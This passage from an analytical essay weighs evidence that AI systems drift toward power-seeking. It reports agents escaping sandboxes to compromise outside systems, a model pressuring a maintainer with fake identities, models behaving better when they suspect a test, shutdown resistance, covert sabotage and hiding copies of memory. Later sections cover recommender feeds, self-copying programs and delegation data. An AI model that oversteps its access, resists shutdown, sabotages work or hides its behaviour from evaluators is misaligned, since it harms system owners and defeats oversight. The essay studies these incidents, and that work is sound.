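
In 2026, several models also took harmful actions outside the systems researchers had set up for them. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent left a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened some of its usual restrictions to see what the models could do. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks.

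In the same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic has described four more incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed.

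Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures what happened. Brinsa makes a similar point about the OpenAI agent, which was being tested on its ability to attack computers and had not developed a political agenda. Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face attack.

These objections are mostly right about motive. A model that breaks into a system because the answer to its test might be there is pursuing its assigned task too aggressively. If it had also kept the access after finishing, or used it to protect itself from future changes, that would suggest it was seeking power for later use. The published accounts of the OpenAI and UK incidents mainly describe actions that served the tasks in progress. The wiki comes closest to a lasting resource, but the agents used it to work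 on their tasks.

The owner of a compromised system is harmed whatever the model's motive, but the motive matters for the drift claim because the two kinds of behaviour should respond to different remedies. Clear limits and a way to report failure honestly should help with a model that is trying too hard to finish its task. A model that seeks power for later use would still have a reason to look for ways around the limits.

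### Models that suspect a test

More recent models do better on some tests of this behaviour. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

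Suppose a model oversteps its limits 40 percent of the time when it believes a situation is real, and 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, researchers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 2, or about 36 percent. If a later version with the same two rates suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, they will measure 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2, or about 4 percent. The measured rate falls by almost nine tenths, even though the later version is just as likely to overstep when it believes a situation is real.

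Nobody knows how much of the fall in misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests is due to models recognising that they are being tested, but there is direct evidence that the effect exists. In the 2025 study, Anthropic found that its model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of test-awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. The model still refrained from blackmail in most cases, but the original figure alone would have missed the cases where it did not.

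Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In 89 percent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with an instruction to accept shutdown, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that thinks it is playing a game may resist shutdown because resisting seems to be the way to win. In the summer study, Gemini 3.1 Pro committed sabotage most often and also suspected a test most often. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

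After the July incident, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with an explicit statement that the target was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 attacked no less often, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. So a belief that nobody could get hurt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

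Counting such remarks does not reliably correct for the problem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In *Instrumental Choices*, where the tasks resembled ordinary work, clear remarks of this kind appeared in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but the researchers could not tell how many models suspected a test without saying so.

### Power-seeking without a workable plan

Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model can acquire a tendency to seek power that doesn't depend on whether its plan could work. If so, clumsy attempts to gain power could be dangerous, even though a system that plans badly is unlikely to take over.

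The danger is that a model can be better at carrying out attacks than at judging whether they would help it gain power. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether an attack on a computer succeeded. No program can similarly check whether the attack brings the attacker closer to lasting control of a country. A model might, for instance, harm patients by disabling a hospital's computers to gain leverage over a government that would never give in.

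Poor judgement also removes one protection. A contented system has a reason to leave people in charge if taking control might fail, but only if it can estimate its chances. A system that thought it was almost certain to succeed would try to take control even if its chances were close to zero.

Taylor concludes that misguided power-seeking could become a risk earlier than power-seeking by systems that can judge their chances, and recommends more attention to "option control", which means limiting what a system can do. Taylor supports this with three invented scenarios. The transcript in which Gemini saved its memory files in public and then hid a copy is a small example of the behaviour Taylor describes, because the public save was certain to alert its operator. But one transcript cannot show that models tend to behave this way. Limiting a model's options would be sensible even if they don't,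 since it also protects against models that pursue their tasks too aggressively.

### What would count as power-seeking

Behaviour should meet three conditions to count as evidence of power-seeking. It should persist under clear instructions, because otherwise the model may have misunderstood what people wanted. It should recur across unrelated tasks, because otherwise it may be a quirk of one scenario. And it should serve goals beyond the current task, because otherwise the model may only be trying too hard to complete that task.

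Palisade's result mostly fails the first condition. In *Instrumental Choices*, models sometimes took shortcuts that were clearly prohibited, but 85 percent of the shortcuts came from three of the seven tasks, and models rarely took one that didn't help with the task in progress. The mislabelling experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The wrong labels served a later goal, shaping the character of future models, and some models kept giving them even when they could decline. But the examples covered only two subjects on which Claude models have strong moral views, and the models were protecting certain values rather than gaining a wide range of options. All of these results fall well short of the catastrophic goal pursuit that Thorstad describes.

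Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that a system counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to a takeover. The same condition applies to milder forms of power-seeking, such as avoiding shutdown. By this standard, a hopeless plan can still be power-seeking. A model that sought power out of habit, without any such prediction, would not qualify.

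Researchers could test for such reasons with the method Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking, which gives copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy would be taught that any credentials it picks up expire when its task ends, and the other that they remain valid for months. Both would then work on many unrelated tasks for which the credentials were useless, with clear instructions not to take them. If the second copy took credentials more often, ambiguous instructions or eagerness to finish the task could not explain the difference. If the copies behaved alike, and still did after much more training on long tasks, that would be good evidence against this step of the drift claim, provided the models had not recognised the test.

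## Evidence from markets, media feeds and self-copying programs

A system could gain control over important outcomes without seeking power, if an optimisation process kept it because that control raised its score. Researchers have looked for this effect in social media feeds and in populations of very simple programs. The effect would matter most in the economy, where data from 2026 shows how much some users delegate to AI agents and how often those users intervene.

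### Russell's claim about feeds

Social media companies train recommendation systems to choose posts that get clicks and other engagement. A system could get more engagement by showing people what they already like, or by changing people so that they are easier to please. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) argued that these systems gradually change users' behaviour to make their choices more predictable. He reasoned that people with extreme views are probably more predictable, so users would become more polarised even if the algorithm had no political leaning.

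Russell based this on theory and simulations, and said that the companies' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible. He was less cautious in *AI Regulation*, his opening statement at a Senate hearing, where he said that social media algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by "manipulating human users and polarizing societies".

The simulation he cited comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell. A simulated user picks an item with a probability proportional to e^(β × v), where v is how well the item suits the user's tastes and β is how predictable the user is. Given one item with v = 1 and another with v = 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98 percent of the time. The researchers made β depend on a user's tastes, so a recommender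 could gain engagement by moving users towards tastes that made them predictable.

Researchers compared a "myopic" recommender, which maximised engagement at the next step only, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement. The long-run recommender achieved more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and made users' tastes converge on a single point. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the myopic one. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes raised the long-run recommender's score to 6.21 and lowered its engagement to 5.28.

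Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had measured how much real systems do this. Their result shows that such manipulation is possible, but not that it happens on any real platform.

The myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less, so a change in users does not by itself show that a system chose posts in order to change them. Suppose an ordinary post earns 0.73 units of engagement each time. A provocative post earns only 0.5, but after two of them the user is so predictable that every later post earns 0.98. Over ten posts, the ordinary ones earn 7.3, while starting with two provocative ones earns about 8.8. A myopic system would never show the provocative post, because it compares only 0.5 with 0.73. A feed that earns less engagement now in order to earn more from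 a changed user later would be evidence of planning.

### Experiments on real feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In this group, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

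Turning the algorithm off made no significant difference to these views among people who had already been using it. Neither turning it on nor turning it off had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The researchers attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts and less than half as many posts from news organisations. New users of the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they later turned the algorithm off. This may also be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. However, people who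 choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

The experiment confirms that a feed can have a lasting influence, but it does not support Russell's account of how that influence works. Polarisation did not rise, and opinion moved toward the content the algorithm promoted. A system that picked engaging posts without regard to their later effects could have produced the same result.

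Deliberately reordering a feed can affect polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a 2024 preprint later published in *Science* in 2025, describes an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. For about a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. The researchers, not an optimisation process, decided which posts to promote. If maximising engagement had favoured hostile posts strongly enough, X's own algorithm should have had a similar effect, but Gauthier and his co-authors did not detect one.

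Selection could also produce influence without planning. If a company tried many ranking rules and kept whichever retained the most users after six months, it would favour rules that made people easier to satisfy, even if no part of the system predicted this. This would support the claim that optimising systems drift toward influence, but not the claim that they drift toward pursuing goals.

A platform could test Russell's explanation by training one recommender on immediate engagement and another on engagement over several months, then assigning users to them at random. The explanation would gain support if the second recommender showed posts that drew less engagement at first but changed users in ways that raised it later.

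### Programs that copy themselves

Self-copying programs are a simpler case because researchers can start without a system that has an aim or a company that sets one. Most early experiments began with a copier written by a person. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray put one into a virtual computer called Tierra, where its mutated descendants competed for processor time and memory, and some became parasites.

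In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and used no fitness score. In every round, the computer joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as a single program and split it in two again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, so most programs did very little at first. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

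Nobody rewarded copying, but the soup had a fixed amount of space, so each new copy replaced something else. The selection rule therefore applies here too, with the number of copies made as the score. If a copier overwrites its partner when it comes first in the pair, and nothing happens when it comes second, the number of copiers grows by about half each round while they are rare. A single copier would fill half the soup in about 30 rounds. In practice, other programs often destroy a new copier before it can spread. When the researchers added one hand-written copier to a random soup, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs.

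The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, since takeovers were at least as common without random mutation. But they had measured takeovers, not the first appearance of a copier. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, built a detector that runs a program beside random noise for five generations and checks how much of it survives. This let them compare ways of finding the first copier:

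| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
| --- | --- |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Random search found copiers faster than interaction did once the researchers adjusted how common each byte was, which is itself a design choice. When they instead mutated about one byte in a hundred at a time, with all bytes equally likely, they needed to test about 440 million programs to find a copier. Interaction was still necessary for copiers to spread, because isolated programs cannot overwrite one another. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that assembled longer strings from pieces copied earlier, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

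The choice of programming language mattered even more. In a version of the language Forth that allows a single byte to copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copiers appeared after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. The shortest copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. Optimisation spread programs that could copy themselves, but whether any appeared depended largely on the rules people had chosen.

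### Why copying is not goal pursuit

A typical copier from the soup is a short loop that copies one byte, moves to the next and repeats. It contains no description of a finished copy and does not check whether it has made one. If the researchers inserted a gap between the two strings, the loop would keep copying into the wrong place, much as the left-turner in the maze stays at the new wall. A goal-directed copier would adjust where it wrote.

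The soup is therefore an example of takeover without goals. It supports Hendrycks's point that selection can spread self-serving traits that nobody intended, but it gives little support to the idea that optimisation turns simple systems into planners. After the takeovers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw different varieties of copier compete for space and change over time, but to support the idea about planners, they would have needed to find programs that changed their method of copying when the usual one stopped working.

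### What people delegate to AI agents

Self-copying programs take over their neighbours' space without anyone's permission, but AI agents mostly gain control of economic decisions because people delegate those decisions to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, such as running code or sending messages. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared to be irreversible, but that number will grow with use unless the share falls. People appeared to be involved in 67 percent of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent in the simplest.

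Anthropic has more detailed data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

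This is plausible, but the rate of interruption does not show how well people are watching. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one turn out of a hundred, a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns might catch every mistake, but will catch only 9 percent of them if the interruptions are unrelated to the mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

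Automatic approval may have increased because users who are comfortable with it are more likely to reach 750 sessions, rather than because individual users changed their habits. In the Price equation, the first explanation is selection among users and the second is transmission, and these figures cannot separate the two.

The data comes from one company, and Claude itself classified it. It covers individual actions, half of them in software engineering, so it cannot show what share of a firm's important decisions agents make. Interruptions also do not show that users are taking back control, since a user who stops an agent to correct it may give it just as much freedom the next day.

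### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. They expect those capabilities to improve quickly and consider advanced AI transformative. But even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want people to ask how to speed up testing, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles or treating current procedures as fixed. Two of them made the same argument about bottlenecks in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

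Anthropic's data partly supports them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well as capability. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. But nearly doubling in three months is not slow, even though the figure later fell somewhat as many new users joined.

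Programming may be unusual because people can quickly test whether an agent's work is good. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to test and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. People have more reason to keep reviewing open-ended work, so they may be slower to delegate it.

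Slow delegation could still leave people with little control, so whether institutions can reverse delegation matters more to the drift claim than whether they can delay it. Removing a bottleneck can also remove a human decision, as when an automated check replaces a committee. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, institutions will have less reason to serve people once they no longer depend on human work.

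### Findings that would confirm or refute dominance

Widespread delegation falls short of dominance as long as owners can withdraw an agent's authority and carry on with their business.

To find out whether competition is taking that ability away, researchers could follow firms in the same industry for several years and record which decisions on spending, hiring or product releases need a person's approval. Simply comparing the firms' growth would be misleading, because well-run firms might both adopt agents early and grow faster for other reasons. A large company could instead require human approval in randomly chosen branches. Researchers could also study a law that imposed the requirement on only some firms. If the branches or firms that kept human approval steadily lost customers, and lost them faster as agents improved, this would support the claim that competition pushes people out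 of decisions. If they kept their customers, perhaps because they avoided expensive mistakes, the pressure would be too weak to produce dominance by itself.

Researchers should also count how often organisations take authority back. In the slower of the earlier market examples, delegation dies out if more than 2.8 percent of delegating firms return to human decision-making each year, so even uncommon reversals could matter. Researchers would also need to record why each firm reversed its decision and whether it delegated to agents again a year or two later.

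In the experiment on X, turning off the algorithm did not undo its apparent influence, so a further check is whether organisations can still function after withdrawing authority from an agent. A firm might cancel an agent's permissions and then discover that nobody left on its staff knows how to do the work. If this became common in banks, power companies or governments, people would be unable to take back control even though they had the right to, which would be strong evidence for dominance. It would be strong evidence against dominance if organisations regularly withdrew authority from agents, kept running and stayed competitive, even though agents were cheaper.
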